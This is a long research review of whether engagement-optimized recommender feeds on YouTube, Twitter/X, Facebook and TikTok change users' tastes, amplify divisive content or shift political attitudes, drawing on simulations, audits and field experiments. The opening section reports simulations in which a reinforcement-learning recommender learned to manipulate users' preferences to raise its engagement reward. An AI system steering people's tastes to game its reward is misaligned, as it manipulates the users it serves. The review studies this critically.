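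Kasirzadeh and Evans separate two questions that Russell's passage treats as one. Changing users is *learnable* if it would raise the reward and the system is able to do it. A system *exploits* it only if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on people's tastes. The simulated system meets this second condition. Nobody can test for it directly on a real platform, because that would require training the same system on people whose tastes never respond to recommendations.

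A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the best source, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because their program still converged on the manipulative plan every time they retrained it. But it also means that manipulation added little reward even in a world designed to permit it, and a real recommender with noisy data might never detect so small an advantage. They had deliberately chosen a learning method that provably reaches the best plan eventually, which production systems are not guaranteed to do.

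All three papers assume that recommendations can change people's tastes, and the researchers set how much. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge choosing a setup in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive to change users. The simulations support the conditional part of Russell's claim, that a system rewarded for future engagement can learn to change people if doing so increases engagement, but they don't show whether it does on YouTube.

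### What YouTube tested

YouTube was already using reinforcement learning in production when Russell's book appeared. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the many models that pick candidate videos for YouTube's ranker. The model's training credits each recommended video with the user's activity over the following 4 to 10 hours, so it did have a training signal for influencing later behavior.

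The training signal was poorly suited to teaching the three-phase plan. The model learned from logs of what earlier recommenders showed, so engineers had to correct for what those systems tended to recommend. They weighted each logged example by the probability that the new model would recommend that video, divided by the probability that the old systems did. Chen and colleagues applied this weight to the current recommendation but not to later ones, because multiplying many such ratios makes the estimates very unstable. A video's credit therefore depended on what people did next under the old recommenders. A plan that works only if the new system follows up in a particular way would be hard to learn from this signal, although repeated retraining on fresh logs could approach it in small steps. The model was also trained on rewards from only the next few hours, which left out changes in taste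 that take weeks.

Engineers are still working on that limitation. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) multiplies the ratios over several consecutive recommendations, which should credit sequences more accurately.

Chen and colleagues reported three live experiments, each lasting several days:

- Adding some randomness to the recommendations, and training on the results, raised viewing time by 0.07%.
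- Correcting for the old systems' habits didn't change viewing time significantly, but people watched 0.53% more videos.
- Adapting the correction to a page of several videos raised viewing time by 0.85%, while the number of videos watched fell by 0.16%.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that each improved version became the baseline for the next test, so the gains can't be added up. Every test compared one version of the reinforcement learner with another, so the results don't show whether looking ahead helped.

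Ie and colleagues came closer to answering that. For three weeks they gave a small share of visitors to YouTube's home page a ranker that replaced the predicted immediate engagement with a long-term estimate. The rest kept the regular ranker, and both versions used the same inputs and network design. In simplified form, the new version learned from this target:

target = engagement with this video + discounted long-term value of the next page

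YouTube's long-term ranker, which took later engagement into account, produced sessions with significantly more engagement time throughout the test. The gain could have come from introducing people to series they went on to enjoy, from leaving them more satisfied, or from changing what they wanted. Neither YouTube paper reports any measure of users' tastes before and after.

In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". Russell, a coauthor, had been considerably more confident in his book. Meanwhile, the conditions for his claim have become more common, since by 2024 YouTube was also using reinforcement learning in its final ranking. A convincing test would randomly assign users to a myopic ranker or a long-term one and ask them about their interests repeatedly over months.

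### Drift without a plan

A recommender can also change users' tastes when nothing in the system rewards it for doing so. Suppose a viewer has a 21% chance of clicking on a political video and a 20% chance of clicking on a cooking video, and each video seen raises the chance for its subject by one percentage point. A myopic ranker, which maximizes only the chance of the next click, shows politics every time. After twenty recommendations, the viewer's chance of clicking on a political video is 41%, and the chance for cooking is still 20%.

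In another kind of feedback loop, the person stays the same but the software's model of them narrows. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten items whose rewards run from 1 to 10, and an old recommender that showed the worst ones most often. A new model trained on the old logs without correction recommends each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old system showed it. The best item then gets only 4.5% of recommendations, while the two middle ones get 13.6% each. On YouTube, correcting for this in a reinforcement learning recommender weakened the loop, nearly tripling the share of candidates from outside the most recommended videos.

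An audience can also become more extreme without anyone changing their mind. Krueger and colleagues give the example of an outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. The outlet's recommender becomes more accurate because the remaining readers are easier to predict. To the company, this looks much like the effect Russell described.

A fixed formula, with no learned strategy, also caused the drift toward more extreme reading on D'Ignazi and colleagues' news site. Such feedback loops need only a ranker that follows past behavior and people who respond to what they see, so they are a simpler explanation than a learned strategy when a platform's users drift.

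A learned strategy for changing users should leave different evidence, because it has to give up some immediate engagement first. Kasirzadeh and Evans's program spent about a quarter of each session on articles that the user could be expected to ignore. A myopic ranker would do that only by mistake or as deliberate exploration. A company with a long-term ranker could identify the recommendations that scored badly on immediate response but well on future value, and check whether the people who received them later wanted different things.

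## Do engagement-ranked feeds show more divisive or harmful material than other feeds?

Simulations can show that a ranker might push people toward extreme material, but measuring how much of it a feed contains requires counting real posts. In an invented example, 12 of the first 100 posts in a user's ranked feed attack the opposing political party. To find out whether the ranking put them there, researchers need a second feed for comparison, and which feed they choose can reverse the answer.

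| Baseline feed | Hostile posts per 100 | Amplification in the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts from followed accounts | 8 | +50% |
| Posts the user says they want to see | 5 | +140% |
| Random sample of everything on the platform | 15 | −20% |

Amplification is how much more often the ranked feed shows a type of content than the baseline feed does, so 0% means that both show it equally often. All three rows describe the same 12 posts, so a claim that a platform amplifies hostility is incomplete unless it includes the baseline.

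Most audits use a chronological feed as the baseline. On X, this is the "Following" tab, which shows posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow. The ranked "For You" tab also includes posts from other accounts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), which compares the two tabs, notes that they therefore differ in their pool of posts as well as in their ranking.

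The ranking also affects which accounts people follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to the chronological or the ranked feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one were more likely to follow conservative accounts. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. An auditor who used these feeds as a baseline would underestimate the ranking's effect, because the baseline already includes some of it.

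### Anger and hostility on Twitter in 2023

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) addressed the question most directly in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users who visited the site at least a few times a week. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

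Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged which emotions the author expressed, reported which emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was and whether its author was attacking the other side, and said how it made them feel about both sides. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which made it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

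The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings varied in the chronological feed.

| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other side | +0.24 |
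| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average tweet in the ranked feed angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological feed, and a difference of 0.24 would make it more hostile than about 59%. The ranked feed was clearly angrier and somewhat more hostile, but the ratings for the two feeds still overlapped a lot. The researchers got similar results when they had GPT-4, a language model, rate the tweets in place of the participants.

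The researchers expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. People did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The last row of the table matters most to the argument about metrics. People wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's. That is hard to explain if the ranked feed contains more anger simply because people enjoy angry tweets and a chronological feed gives them no way to ask for more. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer, so for politics, time spent and stated preferences favored different feeds. For tweets as a whole, people slightly preferred the ranked feed. Stated preferences are also an imperfect guide to what people value, because people may give survey answers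 that reflect well on them.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the roughly 20 tweets that person had rated. They gave a tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person did not want to see more like it. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets and broke ties at random. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

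However, the feed based on what readers said they wanted was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from their political opponents. It contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many on the other side. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranking.

The researchers fixed much of this with a small change, breaking ties in favor of tweets that weren't hostile. The feed then contained far fewer hostile tweets and didn't show people more from their own side. Both experiments had only about 20 tweets to choose from for each person, about half of them already selected by engagement ranking. Polite tweets from opponents may have been too rare in this pool for anyone to ask for them. A platform has a much larger pool, so the benefit and the drawback could both be larger or smaller there.

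The participants were younger than Twitter users overall, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43% in a 2020 national survey. The audit also covers only one short period, so it would miss any lasting effect of the ranking on what people write.

*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), a separate audit from around the same time, also found more emotional tweets in the ranked feed than in a chronological one. The finding about emotion on Twitter in this period therefore doesn't depend on a single sample.

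### X in 2023 and 2024

Gauthier and colleagues also recorded the first 100 posts in each tab, for 784 people at the start of their experiment and 599 at the end. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organizations wrote 11% of the posts in the ranked feed and 27% in the chronological one. The shares were 27% and 22% for political activists, and 52% and 42% for entertainment accounts.

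They didn't measure anger or hostility, so they can't confirm whether Milli's results for X still held a few months later. Replacing news reports with activists' posts probably makes political discussion more partisan, but that is an inference from who posted, not from what they wrote.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, avoided the problem of different pools of posts by studying only posts from accounts that people followed. They collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. A language model labeled each post with the values it expressed, from a standard psychological list of 19 that includes tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. The researchers compared these labels with each person's ranking of their own values, using a correlation that runs from 1 (the same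 order) to −1 (the reverse order).

The values in posts from followed accounts correlated moderately with people's own values (0.30), but the values that the ranking promoted correlated negatively with them (−0.15). The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

The researchers suspect that replies skew the feed away from users' values. People's likes and reposts correlated with their values (0.22 to 0.41), but their replies hardly did (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with conservative posts could therefore see more of them.

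This explanation fits the mechanism behind Facebook's weight on comments, but the evidence for it is limited. Only 6.8% of the recorded reactions were replies. If that share applies to the 961 reactions whose posts had value labels, the result for replies is based on about 65 reactions. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites recent audits that found amplification of low-credibility content on X. This is narrower than finding that falsehoods are amplified in general, because sources with poor reputations also publish true stories.

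### Which parties gained

Twitter's engineers had a better baseline than outsiders because they could assign users at random. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2022) used a control group of nearly 2 million daily users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed. It compared how often tweets by elected legislators in seven countries reached people with and without the ranking. In six of the countries, the ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In the United States, it also favored right-leaning news sources.

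The largest gaps between parties were in Canada and the United Kingdom, according to The Conversation's *Twitter’s algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*. In Canada, amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives, meaning that Liberal tweets were 1.43 times as likely to appear in a ranked feed as in a chronological one, and Conservative tweets 2.67 times as likely. In the United Kingdom, amplification was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. All four parties gained exposure, which may be partly because people with the ranked feed saw more posts in total, so the gap between parties is more informative than either party's figure.

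The gap between parties disappears at the level of individual politicians. Huszár and colleagues found no significant link between a politician's party and how much the ranking amplified that politician. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites this as a case in which the unit of analysis changes the answer even though the platform assigned users at random. Both results could hold if a few famous members gain a great deal. If one politician's tweets reach three times as many people and those of 99 colleagues reach no more than before, the party's total rises but the typical member gains nothing.

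Huszár and colleagues also found no evidence that far-left or far-right parties were amplified more than moderate ones. This counts against the simple idea that engagement ranking amplifies whatever is most extreme. It is consistent with the finding that the ranked feed contained more partisan tweets, because legislators write only a small part of what people read about politics.

Later studies of X found differences in the same direction. In the summer of 2023, conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological feed, while liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%, respectively. Even for Democrats, 9.3% of the political posts in the ranked feed were conservative, compared with 5.4% in the chronological feed.

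In Bouchaud's audit, the effect depended on the reader. For 51 far-left participants, the ranking amplified tweets from far-left accounts they followed by 21.8%, though the small sample leaves a plausible range of 5% to 43%. A feed can favor conservatives overall and still show left-wing readers more from the left-wing accounts they follow.

None of these audits isolates why the feeds favored one political side. Engagement ranking could favor a side because its posts draw more reactions, or because its supporters react more. A platform's owner could also have changed the ranking for reasons other than engagement, although the rightward tilt on Twitter predates Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of the company.

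### Rewarding reactions on a test site

The 2025 experiments by D'Ignazi and colleagues used a different baseline, a shared ranking that counted only clicks. Because the researchers built the site themselves, they knew exactly how this baseline differed from their personalized ranking, which rewarded highlights. Outside auditors of X and TikTok don't know that much about the feeds they compare.

Researchers first measured how 432 people responded to ten articles shown in random order. An article was about 9% more likely to be clicked than the one directly below it, so the top article was a little over twice as likely to be clicked as the bottom one. After clicking, about half of the people with extreme views said they would like or share the article, compared with 30% to 40% of moderates and centrists.

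Another 1,534 people then used the rankings while their clicks and highlights changed the order. With the click-only ranking, centrist articles had an average position of 2.4 and extreme-right articles 7.7. With the other ranking, right-leaning readers saw extreme-right articles at an average position of 3.2 and centrist ones at 5.5. Clicks on extreme articles from a reader's own side rose by about 20% among both left- and right-leaning readers, mostly at the expense of centrist news. Centrist readers' choices didn't change significantly.

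Reading became more extreme on gender policy, vaccination and immigration, but the increase on climate change wasn't statistically significant. The researchers ran only three independent rankings for each subject and condition, so chance in the early clicks could have affected the size of the differences.

In their simulations, which changed one setting at a time, personalization had a stronger effect than the reward for highlights. Some of what critics attribute to counting reactions may therefore come from sorting people into separate audiences, which a feed ranked by satisfaction could also do.

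### TikTok

TikTok's "For You" feed depends almost entirely on recommendations, so researchers have no list of followed accounts to use as a baseline. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) instead compared 323 automated accounts that ran between April and November 2024. Most accounts first watched up to 400 videos favoring one party, and a control group watched none. Over the next six days, the accounts watched what TikTok recommended.

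Over the months, TikTok responded to the training by showing both Democratic and Republican accounts more videos that matched their side. But Republican accounts got about 11.5% more matching videos than Democratic ones. Democratic accounts were also more than twice as likely as Republican accounts to get videos attacking their own party (14.2% versus 5.8%). Both groups received more videos attacking the opposing party than praising their own.

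The cause of the skew is harder to identify. Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models in which recommendations depended only on public figures such as likes, comments and plays, and the real skew was substantially larger than these models predicted. The models left out how long people watch each video, which isn't public, and a 2021 news report said that TikTok predicted viewing time. The researchers calculated how strong a hidden signal would have to be to explain the gap, but they couldn't determine whether the cause was the ranking rules, the supply of videos or something else. They could classify only about a quarter of the recommendations, because the rest had no English transcript.

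The study found an imbalance between two kinds of account during one American election. Because it didn't compare TikTok with a chronological feed, it doesn't establish that TikTok shows more divisive material than such a feed would.

On harmful material outside politics, *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) cites research in which TikTok recommended eating-disorder videos to vulnerable users within minutes of their opening an account. The lack of a comparison with other feeds matters less here, since a handful of such videos could hurt a sick teenager whichever feed showed them. *Beyond the Checkbox* reviews the audits that European law requires of large platforms. It found inconsistent approaches and no methods capable of assessing how complex algorithms behave, so the audits don't fill the gaps that outside researchers leave.

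### YouTube's rabbit holes

Critics of YouTube made a stronger claim than critics of Twitter. They alleged that recommendations led viewers step by step from ordinary videos to extremist ones, down a "rabbit hole." Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, using 330,925 videos from 349 channels. They sorted the channels into mainstream media, the alt-right and two milder groups that might serve as gateways: the "Intellectual Dark Web," a loose set of commentators critical of progressive politics, and the "alt-lite," which is closer to the alt-right but doesn't openly embrace white supremacy.

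"Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube" analyzed more than 2 million recommendations collected between May and July 2019. Alt-lite videos were easy to reach from Intellectual Dark Web channels, but alt-right videos could be reached only through YouTube's channel recommendations, not its video recommendations. Many people who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented on videos from the milder groups. Recommendations that led people toward more extreme videos would produce this pattern, but so would people's politics moving right for other reasons.

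A map of recommendations shows which videos a viewer could reach, but not how many viewers watch them. Suppose that one recommendation in 20 leads to an extremist video. A program that clicks at random for ten steps has a 40% chance of landing on at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A viewer with no interest in such videos might scroll past them every time, while another who wants them would search for the channel by name.

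In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), Muhammad Haroon and colleagues described two earlier audits by programs without a viewing history, in which about 5% and 16% of the paths led from moderate to extreme channels. They argued that such audits probably underestimate how often YouTube's recommendations lead to extreme channels, because the recommendations adapt to what people watch. Audits of real viewers include that adaptation, but they can't separate YouTube's influence from the viewers' own intentions. Haroon and colleagues therefore gave their programs political viewing histories before auditing the recommendations.

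Their preprint concluded that YouTube directed users, especially those on the right, toward increasingly radical videos. The more cautious version published in 2023 found that recommendations matched a program's politics and that, for right-leaning programs, the match grew closer the longer the programs followed the recommendations. It found no meaningful increase in how extreme the videos were. A growing but still small share of recommendations came from channels the researchers classed as problematic.

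Studies of real people suggest more strongly that viewers choose extremist videos themselves. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) followed the browsing of a large panel of Americans from 2016 to 2019 and found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused people to watch far-right videos. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) studied viewers in 2020 and found that the audience for extremist channels was small and already held resentful views about race and gender. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites, and people who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for them.

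*Deradicalizing YouTube* (2022) describes research in which most viewers of far-right videos came from search results, the home page or another website rather than by following chains of recommendations. But YouTube's software also chooses what appears on the home page, so a viewer who arrives from there may still be watching something that YouTube recommended. Subscribing to a channel also leads to more recommendations of it, so the software can keep supplying an audience that it did not create.

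In 2024 Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to separate the effect of YouTube's recommender from the effect of viewers' own choices, using "counterfactual bots." The bots first repeated a real person's viewing history. One bot then continued with the videos the person actually chose, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, following the recommendations led to less partisan viewing than the person's own choices did, and the difference was largest for people who watched the most partisan material. This is the most informative baseline in the YouTube literature because it approximates what the same viewer would have seen without choosing. The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the recommender pushes typical viewers to extremes.

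However, most of this evidence comes from after YouTube began demoting borderline videos in January 2019. Ribeiro's recommendations date from the months just after the announcement, and the 2020 and 2024 studies describe the system after the change. A finding of no harm in 2020 can't refute a complaint about 2016. The panel from 2016 to 2019 is the main evidence for the earlier years. It makes mass radicalization by recommendation unlikely, but doesn't show what happened to a small number of heavy viewers. Nobody has published an experiment from those years that randomly switched the recommender off.

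### Divisive feeds without engagement ranking

For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023), Facebook allowed researchers to move some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed around the 2020 American presidential election. These users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. On Facebook, ranking therefore increased one kind of harmful material and reduced another. The experiment took place after the company had stopped counting angry reactions and reduced its use of downstream MSI, so it can't show what the feed contained in 2018.

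In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a simple social network with no recommender trained to maximize engagement. Its members were language models playing people with different politics, and they could post, repost and follow one another. The members still formed like-minded clusters, a few accounts received most of the attention, and posts from the most partisan members spread further than others. A chronological feed didn't solve these problems.

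The likely cause is that people repost whatever provokes a reaction, and each repost introduces the original poster to potential followers. Over time, people come to follow many of the accounts that are best at provoking reactions. The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate depends on how well a language model imitates a partisan. But if real networks grow this way, the 0.24 increase in hostility that Milli and colleagues measured is what Twitter's ranking added to a feed that users' own reactions had already made more divisive.

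## Does what the feed shows change people's politics?

Milli and colleagues found that in early 2023, Twitter's ranked feed showed angrier political tweets than a chronological feed, and that those tweets left readers feeling slightly worse about their political opponents. But participants rated single tweets as they read them. To learn whether a feed changes what people think after they close the app, researchers have to alter it for days or months and then survey the users. Several teams have done so, nearly always in the United States. One of their main measures is affective polarization, or hostility toward people who support the opposing party. Surveys often measure it with a "feeling thermometer," on which respondents rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

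### Three changes to Facebook's feed in 2020

Around the 2020 presidential election, Facebook (now Meta) worked with outside academics on a set of experiments. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) write in one resulting paper, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, that the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, took no payment, and could publish whatever they found. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

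The volunteers were unusual. About 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation on Facebook agreed to take part, and the control group spent 73% more time on the site each day than the average American user. The researchers weighted their results to correct for differences in activity, political leaning and number of friends, but this can't correct for unmeasured differences.

The first experiment, by Guess and colleagues, tested a chronological feed for three months, with samples of about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023). People spent less time on both platforms, 36% more on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, and the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. Posts from sources that shared the user's politics fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed. The researchers detected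 no change in affective polarization, how far apart people were on the issues, what they knew about the election or whether they voted.

The second experiment removed reshared posts, which Facebook's own staff had blamed for spreading misinformation and hostility. Participants without reshares saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They spent about 5% less time on Facebook than the control group (1.64 times the average user's daily time, compared with 1.73). The surveys showed no significant difference in polarization, trust in the media, belief that the election was legitimate or support for political violence. The clearest psychological effect was that participants without reshares knew less about the news, though this result held only for the volunteers themselves and not after weighting.

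Nyhan and his co-authors ran the third experiment, with 23,377 people. They lowered the rank of everything posted by friends, groups and pages that shared the user's politics, whether or not the post was political. Such posts fell from 53.7% of what people saw to 36.2%, replaced mostly by posts from sources with no clear leaning and only slightly by posts from the other side. People saw less uncivil language and less content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation, but they engaged with a larger share of the like-minded posts that still reached them. None of the eight attitudes chosen in advance changed measurably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them.

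The results are evidence against the idea that breaking up like-minded feeds would quickly calm American politics. They are weaker evidence that feeds have no influence, because politics was a small part of what most people saw. For the median user, political posts made up 6.9% of the feed, and 55% of those came from like-minded sources. That is roughly 38 of every 1,000 posts, so cutting like-minded political posts by a third removes about a dozen.

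The chronological feed also changed several things at once. If falsehoods and insults both increase hostility, a feed with more falsehoods and fewer insults could leave people about as hostile as before, even though each kind of post had an effect.

### A control group that changed

The experiments ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020, and compared each altered feed with Facebook's normal one. But the normal feed was also changing. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) objects that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to its ranking during this period. Many were meant to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election, when false claims of voter fraud were spreading.

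Guess and his co-authors did not report these changes. They found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and some readers took this to mean that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta to count views of news links in the year around the experiment. From election day until early March 2021, the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than usual.

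As a rough calculation, if the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts, the ranked feed contained about 59. Without a 24% cut, it would have contained about 78 (59/0.76). That is still fewer than the chronological feed, but the reduction would have been 22% instead of 41%. The true correction is uncertain because the emergency changes came partway through the experiment, the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, and Bagchi and his co-authors concede that a surge of election falsehoods may have affected their estimate.

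Guess and his co-authors had already acknowledged in their paper that their results might have been different if they had compared the chronological feed with another ranking system. That answers the objection that Facebook ranked posts differently in 2018 or 2022, but it doesn't fully answer the objection that the comparison feed changed during the experiment, because readers had no way of knowing about that change.

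The objection weakens the finding about attitudes less. The emergency changes widened the difference in untrustworthy news between the two feeds, and people's politics still didn't detectably diverge. But the changes may also have affected hostile posts, and the public doesn't know exactly what most of the 63 did or when each began. Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms don't register changes to their algorithms in advance, as researchers do with their study plans. A company that knows it is being studied could improve its feed just for the length of the study.

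### Moving hostile posts on X

The Meta experiments changed the order or the sources of posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how much hostility people saw. They did this without X's help by asking 1,256 Democrats and Republicans to install a browser extension during the 2024 campaign. The extension intercepted each person's "For You" feed and sent it to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including animosity toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. About one post in ten had at least four of these features and counted as hostile.

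For the first three days, the extension monitored people's feeds without changing them. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another, while control groups kept their usual feeds. The first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group, and the second saw 23% more than its own.

The day after the experiment, people who had seen less hostility rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did (0.17 to 4.79). Both results are only just statistically significant, but they point in opposite directions, as they should if hostile posts were the cause. Short surveys inside the feed showed similar shifts, along with changes in anger of about 5 points out of 100, but the changes in emotion had disappeared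 by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants hadn't noticed that the extension affected what they saw, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, November 2025) has as its main result the effect of hostile posts, however they reach the feed. The experiment didn't compare X's ranking with another one. The link to engagement is also indirect, because hostile posts drew no more engagement than other political posts. But political posts drew more than non-political ones, so a ranker optimized for engagement would probably show more political posts, including hostile ones.

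### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested the ranking itself in a seven-week experiment in 2023. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand and the rest had been using the ranked one, so random assignment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

Switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions to the right. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favorably. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats,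 but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Switching the algorithm off did nothing measurable to people's opinions. Neither change affected partisanship or affective polarization.

The table gives effects in standard deviations so that the experiments can be compared. Piccardi's team reported degrees, and the conversion assumes that Americans' ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 20 to 25 degrees, so those figures are approximate.

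| Experiment | Length of change | Effect on affective polarization | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues: chronological feed | 3 months | None detected | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues: fewer like-minded sources | 3 months | None detected; 0.12 or more ruled out | None detected; 0.12 or more ruled out |
| Piccardi and colleagues: far fewer hostile posts | 7 days | 0.08 to 0.11 lower | Not the subject |
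| Piccardi and colleagues: more hostile posts | 7 days | 0.10 to 0.12 higher | Not the subject |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm on | 7 weeks | None detected | 0.12 more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm off | 7 weeks | None detected | None detected |

An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is small and would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. The effects on X are also no larger than those the like-minded experiment on Facebook could not rule out, so the results conflict less than the headlines "feeds polarize" and "feeds don't polarize" do.

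### One sitting with YouTube

The evidence on YouTube comes from much shorter exposure. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues described four experiments with almost 9,000 participants. They built a YouTube-like site with real videos and real YouTube recommendations. They altered the recommendations so that some people got a balanced choice while others got mostly videos that agreed with the one they had just watched or that grew more extreme.

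The altered recommendations changed what people watched but had little consistent effect on their policy views. Liu and her co-authors concluded that the burden of proof now lies with those who say recommendations polarize people. That seems right about the effect of a single session on an ordinary viewer. But the researchers said their experiments couldn't detect very small effects, and the experiments weren't designed to show what years of viewing do to the few people who watch extremist channels for hours.

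### Why the answers differ

The type of change to the feed matters more than the length of the experiment. A one-week change on X affected hostility, while three-month changes on Facebook had no detectable effect on it. Piccardi's extension removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts and left the rest of the feed alone, whereas Meta's experiments altered thousands of posts about babies, recipes and sports to reach a few about politics.

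A feed's effects might also build up over time, which none of these trials has measured. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that their effects equal about three years of the recent growth in hostility between American parties. That comparison means little if a week's effect fades within another week, but the effect of a hostile feed over several years could be large if the weekly effects add up. Nobody surveyed the participants again a few months later to find out.

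X also seems to show people more politics than Facebook does. In the extension study, 32% of the posts people viewed on X concerned politics or social issues, several times the share of political posts in the median Facebook feed. The definitions weren't identical, and the study recruited only people whose feeds contained at least some politics, but a difference this large is probably real. X tended to promote conservative posts, too. Gauthier's result may therefore depend on the choices of X's owner, and it doesn't establish that ranking by engagement moves people to the right on other platforms.

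Gauthier and colleagues argue that turning the ranked feed on and turning it off had different effects because of the accounts people follow. People new to the ranked feed began following more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. When existing users of the algorithm turned it off, they kept the accounts they had found through it, so their chronological feeds still showed much of the same political content. If they are right, Guess's experiment on Facebook came too late to find the effect, because its participants had already used ranked feeds for years.

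This explanation is good but unproven. People who had chosen X's chronological feed were older, had more education and followed the news more closely than people who kept the default. Reweighting the sample to remove these differences didn't change the result, but the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how much they like to control what they see. An experiment that turned a ranked feed on for new Facebook users would be a better test, but nobody has published one.

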